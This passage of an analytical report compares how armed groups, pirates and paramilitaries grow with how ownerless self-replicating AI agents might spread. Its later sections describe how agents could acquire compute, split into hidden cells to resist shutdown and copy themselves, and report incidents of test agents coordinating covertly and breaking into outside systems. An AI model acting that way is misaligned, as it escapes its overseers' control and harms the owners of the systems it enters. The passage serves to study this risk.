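This suggests that easily taxed wealth does not always make the strongest groups. Coltan brought groups a good income for little work, while gold gave them a reason to build something closer to a government. The NDC-R, a militia formed in 2008, built an extensive administration. In September 2017 it had 2,377 fighters and administrators, controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults, or about 16 for each of its members. It held a census, collected a monthly tax from each adult and issued mining permits. It also taxed businesses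 at 10 percent of their turnover, a rate set to compete with the Congolese state's.

Many of the men who settled in gold villages were soldiers of the Congolese army collecting illegal taxes for themselves, so the gold results only partly show rebels growing at the state's expense. The other groups, however, accounted for the growth in tax offices. The soldiers ran one in only 16 percent of the years in which they controlled a village, compared with 68 percent for regional militias.

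The study also records where armed groups were, but not how many members each had. A rise in the number of occupied villages could come from one large group or several new ones. Villagers were recalling events up to twenty years old, though they probably remembered who had controlled their village better than they remembered prices.

### When the state takes the revenue away

If armed groups settle and tax only where they expect to stay, driving them out should lead them to rob the people they had taxed. In 2009, a military operation in eastern Congo stopped armed groups from taxing villages they had been running. Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues found in *On the Ends of the State* that the same groups then returned to plunder those villages. In Olson's terms, a gang that can count on only two more years earns far more by raiding than by taxing.

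In a fuller account, Henn and colleagues report that plunder did not increase when the state negotiated with rebels instead. But negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form. Cutting off an armed group's taxes may still weaken it over time, as the loss of coca districts seems to have weakened the FARC, but villagers can suffer badly in the meantime if the army leaves them unprotected.

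### Which revenue lasts

There is good evidence that money increases violence where armed groups are already active. The evidence that it makes the groups larger is weaker, because none of these studies counts their members from year to year. Groups seem to hold power longest when they can collect revenue only by staying among the people who produce or spend it, for example by taking a share of every coltan bag or taxing a village market. Donations and plunder can fund attacks, but they give a group no reason to govern.

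The Congolese data end in 2013, but the recent rise in gold prices allows a new test. In October 2025 gold passed $4,000 an ounce, more than twice its average price in 2012. If the pattern holds, armed groups should be moving into gold-mining villages and setting up tax offices there, in Congo and perhaps in Colombia, where armed groups have been growing since 2018. If they are only raiding more, the pattern may have depended on local conditions in eastern Congo.

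Researchers would need yearly figures for each group's income and membership from its founding, including groups that failed, to settle how much money contributes to growth. Captured ledgers, such as those of the Islamic State in Mosul, contain both figures but come mostly from groups that had already grown. Amnesty files such as Uganda's also cover groups that failed. If interviewers asked former rebels what their group earned and how many members it had each season, researchers could compare the answers with world commodity prices and see whether the money or the recruits came first.

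## Is the state absent, or is it a partner?

An armed group can collect money only if the government fails to stop it. The absence view is that groups grow where the state has too few police, courts and roads to find them, while the partnership view is that they grow where some officials work with them. In eastern Congo, many of the men illegally taxing gold villages were the government's own soldiers.

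The right policy depends on whether the state is absent or a partner. If a group survives because the state is absent, the government should send more police. But if the local police chief works for the group, extra officers may only make him more useful to the group.

### Poverty, mountains and civil war

The best-known evidence for the absence view comes from *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, by the Stanford political scientists Fearon and Laitin (2003). They studied 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 and counted 127 civil wars that each killed at least 1,000 people. Their main results leave out 13 wars against colonial rulers.

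Like Lewis in her study of Uganda, Fearon and Laitin think that small rebel groups survive by staying hidden. Rebels should therefore do best where local policing is poor and where it is easy to hide. No dataset measures policing directly for all the countries and years they studied, so they used income per head as a proxy for the government's strength. They used the share of mountainous land as a proxy for hiding places.

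The table gives their estimates of the chance that a civil war starts within ten years in an otherwise typical country. Incomes are in 1985 dollars.

| Feature | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $573: 18% | $9,505: 1% |
| Mountains | None: 6.5% | About half the country: 13.2% |
| Population | 1.4 million: 6.4% | 56.3 million: 16.4% |
| Oil as a major export | No: 10% | Yes: 21% |

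Each $1,000 drop in income per head was associated with 41 percent higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. Ethnically diverse countries were no more likely to have a civil war than homogeneous ones with similar incomes. Income inequality and discrimination against minority languages or religions did not help to predict wars either. But the odds were more than five times as high in a country's first two years of independence as in other years. Fearon and Laitin attribute this to new states having just lost the backing of the imperial power's army.

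### What does income per head measure?

Income per head is a questionable measure of state capacity because poverty can cause war in other ways. Fearon and Laitin acknowledge that young men with poor prospects are easier to recruit. They think policing matters more, partly because income predicts war better than the share of young men or the rate of secondary schooling does, but they call this evidence "not definitive". In Dube and Vargas's study of Colombia, violence rose in coffee districts when wages fell, which suggests that recruitment matters too.

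Oil exporters are more prone to war than other countries with the same income. This supports Fearon and Laitin's interpretation, because a government that relies on oil revenue may stay weak even as the country gets richer. If income mattered only because it makes recruits expensive, there should be no such difference. But oil also makes seizing power more profitable, which could explain the result just as well.

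New wars broke out at about the same rate between 1950 and 1999, even though the median country's income roughly doubled. By Fearon and Laitin's estimates, that growth should have reduced the country's odds of war by about 35 percent. As possible explanations, they suggest that small arms became easier to get or that knowledge of guerrilla methods spread, but they call these ideas conjectures.

Their study also cannot distinguish an absent state from one that is a partner. Fearon and Laitin count corrupt governments as weak, along with badly funded and poorly informed ones. A province with no police and a province whose police sell information to the rebels would both fit their theory, and national income cannot show which one a country has. They study civil war, so their results don't cover groups that capture officials quietly, as the Sicilian Mafia did.

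### Ungoverned space

The absence view became American policy after al-Qaeda, which was based in Afghanistan, attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush's 2002 security strategy described failing states as a greater danger to the country than conquering ones. Officials began to talk about "ungoverned spaces", where terrorists and criminals could supposedly do as they liked.

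Patrick (2006) reports in *Weak States and Global Threats* that the CIA identified 50 such zones. The Pentagon trained African forces to control their borders, and the Bush administration defended a trade agreement with Central America as a way to prevent state failure. Gaynor, in *The Colonial Origins of Theorizing Piracy's Relation to Failed States*, traces the idea that failed states create threats to nineteenth-century debates about Southeast Asia, where the British official Stamford Raffles used the link between piracy and failed states as a pretext for intervention.

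Patrick checked the doctrine against the World Bank's governance rankings of 209 countries and territories and found some support for it. Most of the groups on the US list of foreign terrorist organizations had their main bases in weak or failing states. But some of the most serious threats came from countries above the bottom fifth of the rankings. Colombia produced the most cocaine, Saudi Arabia was home to most of the September 11 hijackers, and Russia had many international criminal businesses. Patrick also cited the historian Walter Laqueur, who noted that the world's 49 least developed countries had hardly any terrorism.

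These examples are not a statistical test, and someone defending the doctrine could choose others. Patrick (2017), in *Civil Wars & Transnational Threats*, offers a reason for the pattern. Traffickers need banks, telephones and transport, which collapsed states often lack, so they do better in a country with working infrastructure and corrupt officials. He cites Mexico and South Africa as countries that are not fragile but have a great deal of organized crime.

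Afghanistan, the case that inspired the doctrine, does not fit it well either. In 2001 the Taliban governed most of the country and sheltered al-Qaeda, so al-Qaeda's haven there is better evidence that the state was a partner than that it was absent.

### Al-Qaeda in Somalia

Al-Qaeda sent men to Somalia soon after its central government collapsed in 1991. Patrick reports that in intercepted messages, the men complained about how hard it was to live, raise money and plan operations there. Their difficulties count against the idea that militants thrive without a government. They had little local support, and transport and communications were poor. They were also more exposed to American attacks because there was no Somali government to object.

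The political scientist Ken Menkhaus, whose work Patrick summarizes, concludes that foreign terrorists are better off in badly governed countries that still function, such as Kenya or Pakistan. Officials there may take bribes, and the banks and airports work.

Somalia's own jihadists had fewer of these problems because they spoke the language and knew the clans. Al-Shabaab, which later joined al-Qaeda, took over much of the south in the late 2000s, where it ran courts and collected taxes. The lack of a government that had hindered foreigners helped this local insurgency, which is closer to what Fearon and Laitin's theory predicts.

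### Somali piracy

The International Maritime Bureau, which tracks attacks on shipping, recorded 31 cases of piracy off Somalia in 2007, according to an op-ed from the Washington research institute FDD (2008). In 2009, pirates made 217 attacks and hijacked 47 ships. Somalia had been without an effective central government since 1991, so the lack of one cannot explain why piracy grew so suddenly.

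The op-ed blames large ransoms and the small risk of punishment. But it also describes a 2008 attack on the cargo ship *Al-Khaleej* near the port of Bosaso in Puntland, a self-governing region in northeastern Somalia. Puntland militiamen stormed the ship, and a local court sentenced eleven people to life in prison. So Puntland's authorities could punish pirates when they wanted to.

Coggins, in *Measuring Weakness & Managing Piracy*, compares countries with each other and then regions within Somalia and Yemen. Earlier cross-country studies had found the most piracy in weak states and less in failed ones, but Coggins found that they had left out many of the weakest states for lack of data. When she included them, piracy increased steadily as governments got weaker. Within Somalia, however, she found a different pattern.

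| Region | Local authorities | Piracy |
|---|---|---|
| Areas close to anarchy | Few or none | Occasional, simple attacks |
| Puntland | Stable and open to bribes | Large ransom business |
| Somaliland, in the northwest | Stable and hard to corrupt | Little |

Pirates who hold a ship for ransom may have to guard it for months. They need food for the captives, protection from other gangs, and officials who will leave them alone. Coggins concludes that the collapse of Somalia's national government allowed corrupt local authorities to support piracy without fear of punishment from above. United Nations monitors reported in 2010 that senior officials in Puntland had received money from pirates, which the officials denied.

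The regional pattern is less neat than the table suggests. In November 2008 pirates hijacked the *Sirius Star*, a Saudi supertanker, and anchored it off Harardhere in central Somalia, where local government was weaker than in Puntland. Pirates there may have relied on clan elders or businessmen instead of officials.

The political scientist Justin Hastings argues that pirates who want to sell a stolen ship and its cargo need buyers, ports and transport, which weak states have and failed states usually lack. Pirates who want a ransom mainly need time, and in a failed state nobody interrupts them. He therefore considers weak states more dangerous than failed ones in some respects. Hastings stresses the lack of enforcement behind Somali ransom piracy, while Coggins stresses local order. The pirates may have needed both a coast that no navy or national police force would raid and a local authority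 that kept rival gangs away.

### Somaliland and Indonesia

Somaliland, which declared independence in 1991, has a long coast but had little piracy. The usual explanation is that it had a working government. In *Order beyond the state*, Hastings and Phillips (2018) argue that its institutions were too weak to explain the difference. They attribute it instead to a common belief in Somaliland that its people are naturally orderly, unlike other Somalis. This is hard to test, because years of peace may have led people to believe they are orderly. But if the institutions were as weak as Hastings and Phillips think, weak government was not enough to produce piracy.

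The pattern is similar in Indonesia, which has a much stronger national government. Daxecker and Prins, in *Pirate Lands*, note that some islands in the Riau archipelago, such as Batam, are known for pirates while others with equally good locations are not. For a sophisticated attack, a boss provides the boat, fuel, hooks and bribe money. Afterwards the pirates need someone to buy what they stole, such as diesel, which dealers resell to truck and boat owners. Daxecker and Prins expect organized piracy where local officials are weak enough to collude but the area is developed enough to have markets.

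*Searching for sanctuary* argues that pirates operate farther from the centres of power as a state gets stronger. This supports the view that the state is absent, since pirates who could rely on official partners would have less reason to keep their distance.

### Why Somali piracy declined and returned

Somali piracy declined after 2011. Foreign navies were patrolling the sea, ships had learned to evade attacks, and many carried armed guards. Puntland also set up a coastal police force with money from the United Arab Emirates. The central government was still weak and contributed little to the decline. Foreign navies did part of its policing, much as British warships did off Africa after pirates had lost Nassau.

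In December 2023 pirates hijacked the bulk carrier *Ruen*, the first such success off Somalia since 2017. Indian commandos recaptured it in March 2024. That month pirates seized another ship, the *Abdullah*, and released it in April, reportedly for a ransom. Many warships had moved to the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, were attacking merchant ships. In November 2025 pirates boarded the tanker *Hellas Aphrodite* but left before a European warship reached it.

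The absence view explains this timing well if foreign patrols count as policing. It explains less well why earlier pirates preferred some parts of the coast to others. Coggins suspects that foreign governments overlooked anti-corruption measures and work with local authorities, a cheaper remedy that had helped against pirates in Indonesia and Bangladesh. These governments assumed that Somalia had no authorities worth working with.

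### Colombia's paramilitaries

Colombia's paramilitaries are a clearer case of partnership. Landowners, traffickers and army officers supported them against the guerrillas, and until 1989 Colombian law allowed the army to arm civilians for self-defence. In July 2001 leaders of the AUC, the paramilitaries' national federation, signed a secret pact with members of Congress, governors and mayors. Courts later convicted dozens of members of Congress for ties to the paramilitaries.

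Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, in *The Monopoly of Violence* (2013), ask why an elected government would leave paramilitaries alone. In their model, paramilitaries can deliver votes and prefer some politicians to others. A president who disarms a militia that supports him loses its votes at the next election. He has the most to lose in districts where he would otherwise do badly, so militias that support him should last longest there.

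The economists tested this with Colombian data from 1991 to 2006 and found that paramilitaries influenced elections for Congress and the presidency. Paramilitaries also tended to persist where they had delivered votes to presidential candidates with similar views, especially where the candidate would otherwise have been less popular. The economists' model explains why a whole government might cooperate with an armed group, whereas Dal Bó and colleagues' model explains how a group uses bribes and threats to get one official to cooperate.

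The evidence does not prove a partnership, because people who feared the guerrillas may have voted for a hard-line president without any pressure, and the paramilitaries may have stayed in the same districts because the guerrillas were still nearby. The government also did not protect its supposed partners forever. More than 30,000 paramilitaries gave up their weapons between 2003 and 2006 under President Álvaro Uribe, and in 2008 he extradited 14 of their leaders to the United States.

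The state's absence and its partnership with armed groups were also connected in Colombia. The state's weakness created demand for paramilitaries, because landowners had more reason to pay for private armies where the state could not protect them from kidnapping. The paramilitaries' political allies helped them last.

### Protection that the state sells

Snyder and Durán-Martínez, in *Does Illegality Breed Violence?* (2009), describe "state-sponsored protection rackets", in which officials take a share of a criminal group's profits. In return, they don't enforce the law against the group, or they enforce it only against its rivals. Snyder and Durán-Martínez use Mexico and Burma to argue that these rackets can keep an illegal market peaceful, and that anti-corruption reforms can cause violence by breaking them up. In Mexico, for example, cartels went to war with each other after opposition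 governors took office.

However, this theory is mainly about violence, and a peaceful trafficking group may or may not be growing. If officials demand large enough bribes, partnership can cost a group as much as fines and seizures. Partnership is worth more when the police attack the group's competitors, because the group can then take over the competitors' business.

### Seventy-seven million people or more

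The widest survey of criminal governance, *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025), covers 18 countries and uses data from the 2020 Latinobarómetro. Interviewers asked 1,000 to 1,200 people in each country whether there were gangs or other armed groups where they lived and, if so, what those groups did. Fourteen percent of all respondents said that the groups kept order or reduced crime. This would mean that 77 to 101 million people live with criminal governance, or 67 to 90 million after the researchers adjusted the samples to match census data.

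The true number may be higher. In Central America and the Dominican Republic nobody named more than one activity, so people there probably thought they could choose only one. In Colombia, a later survey with more detailed questions found 15 percent, compared with 9 percent in the Latinobarómetro. However, someone who lives near a gang that forbids robbery may not have to obey it, so the estimate covers more people than gangs rule.

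The researchers then looked only at people who had reported a criminal group, to see where such groups govern. Groups were more likely to govern in districts with more police stations and military bases per resident. People who reported criminal governance also had more confidence in the government than people who lived near groups that did not govern.

These results are hard to explain if gangs govern because the state is missing. But they don't support the usual idea of partnership either, because people living with criminal governance were less likely to think the police were corrupt. Uribe and colleagues prefer the explanation Medellín's gang leaders gave, in which the state is an opponent and gangs keep order so that the police stay away.

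The survey cannot prove this. A rich district may attract both police stations and a drug market worth protecting. Residents may not know about a secret deal, and if it keeps the streets quiet, they may think better of the police. Officials can benefit when a gang keeps order, even if they take no money, and Uribe and colleagues suggest that this may be why some states tolerate it.

The absence view may still explain where criminal groups form. People who reported a group in their area had less confidence in the state than people who reported none. Weak government may let gangs form, while nearby police give them a reason to govern.

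### How to tell absence from partnership

The absence view best explains which countries have civil wars and why Somali pirates returned when the warships left. The partnership view better explains why piracy flourished in Puntland but not in Somaliland, and why a group like the Sicilian Mafia could be strong in a regional capital full of officials. National averages can't test either view well, because the two differ on what happens inside a district. The table lists some observations that would help test them.

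| Observation | If absence matters more | If partnership matters more |
|---|---|---|
| The government adds police but keeps the same local officials | The group shrinks | The group holds on or grows |
| The government removes corrupt officials but adds no police | Little changes | The group loses income or has to fight |
| Researchers compare arrests of the group and its rivals | Police seldom arrest either | Police arrest mostly rivals |
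| Researchers date the first official help | It comes after the group has grown | It comes before |

In Medellín, gangs governed more on blocks that were closer to the state. This counts against the view that gangs govern where the state is absent, but it doesn't show that they had a corrupt deal with officials, because they could have been responding to policing. In Mexico, cartels that lost their official protectors raised militias, which shows that the partnership had mattered to them. But they did not collapse, and some went on to conquer new territory, perhaps because they were by then strong enough to do without official help.

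Arrest records would probably be the most useful evidence of whether the state is absent or a partner, because officials can hide a bribe more easily than a pattern of raids. Police might arrest more of a group's rivals because the rivals are easier to catch, so researchers would need to compare groups of similar size and visibility. They could then check whether the pattern changes when a police chief is replaced. If arrests suddenly shift to the group his predecessor spared, the state was probably its partner. If the new chief arrests no more of its members than before, he may have too few police, or the group may have bribed him too.

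## Ownerless AI agents: would they grow like an insurgency or stay a nuisance?

Police can switch off the computer an AI agent runs on, so to survive, an ownerless agent has to copy itself to other computers, which it must either pay for or break into. Researchers call the ability to spread this way and adjust to attempts to stop it autonomous replication and adaptation.

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that people who worry about AI were neglecting the danger of agents that copy themselves. He described how an agent could open an account with a cloud computing company, rent a machine, install its weights there (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and start the copy. He thought the number of agents would probably level off, but that they could still become like an endemic virus. If they also learned to hide and resist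 shutdown, he saw a 60 percent chance of a gradual and irreversible loss of human control.

The post started a long discussion on the internet forum LessWrong. Segerie's co-author, Gedeon, wrote there that much depends on whether such an agent levels off or keeps growing in ability and ambition, and could imagine many scenarios in which it stagnates.

### Wijk's argument from insurgents

Hjalmar Wijk, another participant, argued that AI agents with roughly human abilities might be hard to shut down completely, even if the whole world tried. He assumed that they had money and would need to get computer chips, set them up and avoid the police. He thought they could pay people to buy chips in shops, order more through fake start-ups and rent space from data centres that make few checks on their customers. They could also split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security. Wijk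 cited insurgent groups and hacker networks as precedents, because governments have found them very hard to eliminate even at great expense.

However, he did not claim that rogue agents could get even 5 percent of the world's chips, and he expected their supply to shrink as people handled new chips more carefully. He also did not think persistence alone would let them take over or do significant damage, and thought they would probably need further abilities, many more resources or an existing role in places such as the military.

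History only partly supports Wijk's precedent. The Islamic State survived losing its territory, but most of the Ugandan rebel groups in Lewis's study never established a lasting base. Governments often defeat small groups but seem to have trouble eliminating those that have already grown large.

Copies of one AI model may also be easier to catch all at once than human cells. Suppose there are 100 cells, and the police have a 50 percent chance of finding each one within a year. If they have to find each cell separately, they have practically no chance of finding all 100. But if the same model planned every cell's security and made the same mistake each time, one discovery could expose them all, and the chance of finding all 100 rises to 50 percent. The police find 50 cells on average in both cases. Wijk's argument therefore depends heavily on the cells having different weaknesses.

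### How small could a cell be?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed in the same discussion that an advanced model's weights might take up 5 terabytes and so fit on 8 to 12 servers, each with eight H100 AI chips. Wijk considered a 10-terabyte model on 20 such servers, joined by an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte per second. The servers would have to pass along about 32 kilobytes for every token, or fragment of a word, that the model processes, so the connection could carry the data for about 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halved that figure to be realistic. He thought this setup was borderline but would probably work.

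Such a cell would need 160 chips. At $1 an hour per chip, a price Segerie used as an illustration, it would cost $3,840 a day, or $1.4 million a year. A hundred cells would cost $140 million a year, somewhat less than the Tamil Tigers spent on their war.

If one copy of the agent processes 50 tokens a second, each cell could run 300 copies at once, at about 53 cents an hour per copy. Running an agent may be cheap, but one this large is too big to hide on somebody's laptop. Smaller models can run on much cheaper machines but are usually less capable.

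### Why Ngo expected them to stay marginal

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was not convinced of the threat. He argued that rogue agents would operate at the edges of society and constantly have to fight off attempts to shut them down. The more work they did, the easier they would be to detect. If they spent millions of dollars on computing, they would in effect be large criminal organizations, and the police would have many ways to find them.

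Ngo thought it would be hard to stop the agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing. Greenblatt was less sure, because governments would have to control everyone who bought or rented a server with eight advanced chips. One participant had rented three of them the week before without any identity check.

Ngo's other objection was that rogue agents would fall behind. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies despite having far less hardware. Ngo worried more about the millions of other AI systems that people would be using, some of them for very sensitive work. He made an exception for superintelligent agents, which he thought could overcome all these obstacles.

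Ngo and Wijk disagree less than it first appears. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents that copy themselves, separates how hard it is to prevent replication, how hard it is to shut the agents down afterwards, and how much harm they would do. Wijk mainly addresses the second question and Ngo the third. A population of agents could be impossible to eliminate and still remain only a nuisance.

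### Rohlf on money and computer worms

Rohlf (2024) suggests in *AI Replication* that an agent could earn money by doing freelance work or collecting the rewards that companies offer for finding security flaws. He thinks this would probably earn enough to keep the agent running, but not enough to train a new model. Crime pays better, and he puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million. That could in theory pay for training, but a ransomware attack would also attract the police.

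Agents could also steal computing power, as computer worms do. Worms are programs that break into a machine, copy themselves to it and go on to the next. Early ones could reach more than a tenth of the internet's machines within hours. They became less common in the 2010s, partly because software companies fixed flaws faster and defenders learned to stop outbreaks as they happened. Spies and criminals had also found that an unknown flaw was worth more if they used it quietly. But Rohlf notes that worms are still possible.

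He concluded that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could then find and exploit flaws well enough. That reason has weakened because by October 2026 the AI company Anthropic had gotten models to replicate across a simplified test network. His doubts about whether agents could earn enough to train new models do not depend on what models could do in 2024.

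*The Agentic Clusterfuck* adds that a lone agent would have to compete with agents that firms run more cheaply. Turning to crime might not help, because cartels and intelligence agencies could run criminal agents of their own. The table uses invented earnings to show how competition would affect an agent's growth. Each agent works around the clock and pays $1 an hour for computing. Starting a copy costs $360, enough to run it for 15 days.

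| | Earns $1.50 an hour | Earns $1.10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Savings per day | $12 | $2.40 |
| Days needed to pay for a copy | 30 | 150 |
| Share of agents that defenders must shut down each month to stop growth | 50% | 13% |

A fall of 40 cents in hourly earnings makes the agents much easier to contain. An agent that steals its computing power doesn't have to earn money to keep running, so cutting off payments would do little to stop it. Its growth depends on how many machines it can break into and how quickly their owners notice.

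### Would they make a slowdown harder?

Greenblatt's main worry was an indirect one, that rogue agents could undermine a slowdown in AI development. Governments might one day want a slowdown because development had become too dangerous. Human-run projects need employees, which makes them easier to track, but rogue agents could do the work themselves and might overtake companies that had agreed to slow down.

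Ngo replied that a world able to coordinate such a slowdown could also cut rogue agents off from most of their computing power. Greenblatt agreed that this would reduce the risk, but thought that cutting them off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the companies. He guessed that powerful AI at large might make a serious slowdown "20% less likely to work". He gave no calculation for this figure, which could mean that a 50 percent chance of success would fall to 40 percent (a fifth lower) or to 30 percent (20 percentage points lower).

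*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, takes a similar view of the most capable systems and rates the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors who could find every large training centre might still miss the agents. Barnett accepts that some self-replicating systems could spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm, but even shutting down the internet might not stop a dangerous one.

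Colombia's experience partly supports this worry, because the FARC's peace accord did not stop the dissidents. An agreement between AI companies would not bind ownerless agents either. But the dissidents started with the FARC's commanders and contacts, while rogue agents might start with an outdated model and little hardware.

Governments could also send AI agents to fight the rogue ones. The newsletter Import AI (2026) suggests people may need to release agents that work like white blood cells. Greenblatt thought a full defence might require methods that organizations would refuse to use, such as releasing huge numbers of controlled agents to take resources before rogue agents could, possibly by breaking the law. Such allies can become a threat themselves, as some of Pablo Escobar's enemies did in Colombia.

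### The Rogue Replication Timeline

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on the fictional AI forecast *AI 2027*, describes how such a population might grow. In this scenario, a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies with cryptocurrency and instructions to replicate. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 rogue agents.

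| Aim | Share | Number of agents | Typical origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | People and companies that want an income |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | Governments |
| Other goals | 7% | 7,000 | People who want, for example, to spread a message |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Curious or malicious people, or agents whose safeguards have failed |

In the scenario, there are about a million ownerless agents by early 2027. The author told readers in a reply that the number could reach "a few million instances at most", because the model most of them run on by then needs so much computing power. The author had originally expected larger effects.

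Most of these agents have a patron or had one at the start. Many send their earnings to the people who launched them, and the cyberwarfare agents begin with government money. The author calls them rogue because nobody controls them any longer. But some would not be ownerless by this report's definition, because a government or company could be held answerable for them.

The scenario also contains several patterns from the history of armed groups. Governments hunt the most harmful agents first, which helps keep the share of destructive agents small, while agents that quietly earn money are more likely to survive. Companies that rent out computers profit from the agents and oppose stricter identity checks, much as colonial merchants once protected pirates. Unlike Greenblatt, the author expects the agents to make international cooperation easier, because the crises they cause sustain political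 pressure for it.

### What had happened by October 2026

As of October 2026, no population of AI agents had been documented sustaining itself outside a test. The absence of reports is weak evidence against a few well-hidden agents. It is better evidence against the scenario's 100,000, because in that scenario the public panics and government teams hunt the agents within months.

AI models were closer to being able to replicate on their own than the lack of a population of ownerless agents might suggest. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that fairly small models could do many of the tasks replication requires but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic thought they might manage it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security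 Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the company's post. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the chance of AI models spreading by themselves was not zero, but nobody yet knew how large it was.

The scenario may therefore be right about what happens after the agents start spreading, even if it has the date wrong. Their numbers would not necessarily stay low for long after a late start. According to *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic thinks that agents running on household devices might double within days. If they doubled every five days and nobody stopped them, 100 copies would become more than 100,000 in 50 days. By comparison, the scenario's tenfold increase takes about five months, which means doubling every six or seven weeks.

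### What a historical analogy can show

In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems", but people have chosen very different precedents for it. Wijk compared rogue agents to insurgents, which suggests that they would persist, while Rohlf compared them to computer worms, which suggests that defenders would gradually learn to contain them. Ngo compared them to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to build something far worse than nuclear weapons, a comparison that treats the agents as a real but secondary problem.

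*Precedents for the Unprecedented* makes the most systematic use of history, pairing each of thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong with cases where a similar pattern has caused serious harm. For example, Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force and local allies, and the Bolsheviks seized Petrograd by taking its telephone exchanges, bridges and stations. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India.

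Cortés and the East India Company show that a small group can take control of a much larger society. The Company started with commercial aims, so it is a useful warning about agents that only want to earn money.

The cases cannot show how likely these outcomes are, because the author chose them for the harm they caused. The method is reasonable for the essay's stated aim, which is to show that fears about superintelligence follow known patterns. Treating the list as a forecast would be the same mistake the Ugandan rebel leaders made when they expected to repeat Museveni's success.

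An analogy can also fail by matching the stronger side in one conflict with the weaker side in another. Cortés had better weapons than the Aztecs, and a superintelligent AI would have a similar advantage over people. But the agents that Wijk and Ngo discussed would be the weaker side, because they would have roughly human abilities and would face companies with better models and far more chips.

A more careful method is to identify the feature that caused the historical outcome, then check whether AI agents share it. Conditional repression, for instance, works on drug traffickers because they would rather do business quietly than fight the police. Rohlf doubts that the threat of arrest would deter an AI agent in the same way. An agent might still avoid activities that lead to shutdown, depending on its goals and whether it could tell what had provoked the shutdown. Researchers could test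 this in a closed network by shutting down only the agents that attack other machines and seeing whether the rest attack less.

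## Which conditions of growth ownerless AI agents could meet

The armed groups that grew into threats usually had some mix of a haven, an income, recruits, allies in government and a state that was slow to notice them. An ownerless AI agent could have something similar to each of these, but they might be much easier or much harder for it to get than for an armed group. The best evidence so far comes from incidents and experiments with agents that companies or researchers were running.

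### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had assigned them that target. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorized channel, although many were supposed to work alone. About 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers.

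OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic initially found three incidents in which its models had entered real organizations' systems after it had told them that everything around them was simulated.

None of these agents was ownerless, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running them and could stop them once they noticed what was happening. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes two sceptics who blame the people in charge. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, calls the security of the test systems "extremely lax" and says the agents did what their training had rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne considers the break-in an example of negligence. They may well be right, but other people's negligence has also helped armed groups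 grow.

According to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), agents have broken out of their test systems and into other people's computers, but full escape, in which an agent would keep running beyond its developer's reach, was still hypothetical in October 2026.

### Copying in a test network

An escaped agent would need to set up copies of itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models try to break into a prepared computer and install a working AI model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

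The Claude models installed Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. They could not copy themselves because they have no access to their own weights. A small version of Qwen copied itself in 33 percent of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

The researchers had given each target a simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The researchers therefore measured the 81 percent with that obstacle already removed.

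In the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that models could not reliably complete key steps in replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Models also lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected events. The identity checks were not an obstacle in the May experiment, because an agent that breaks into a computer doesn't have to rent one. The experiment is much weaker evidence about long tasks, because the whole chain took less than three hours.

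In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described current AI capabilities as insufficient for a loss of human control. But it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this claim, so the two documents should not count as separate evidence.

### The five conditions compared

| Condition | What human groups had | What an agent would need | Evidence by late 2026 |
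|---|---|---|---|
| Haven | A harbour, a border valley, a neighbouring country at war | Unmonitored computers, or a country that won't act | Agents have run on outside servers, but no lasting base is known |
| Revenue | Coca taxes, extortion, plunder | Paid work, fraud or cryptocurrency that covers its costs | Agents with owners have made and lost large sums |
| Recruitment | Farmers, prisoners, captured sailors | Hardware for each copy, and people for physical jobs | Copying works against weak test computers |
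| Protection | Bribed police, politicians who wanted votes | People who gain by keeping it running | Arguments and models, but no known case |
| Late recognition | Officials who saw a defeated group or common criminals | Activity that looks like ordinary computing | OpenAI noticed the July break-in more than a week late |

### Haven

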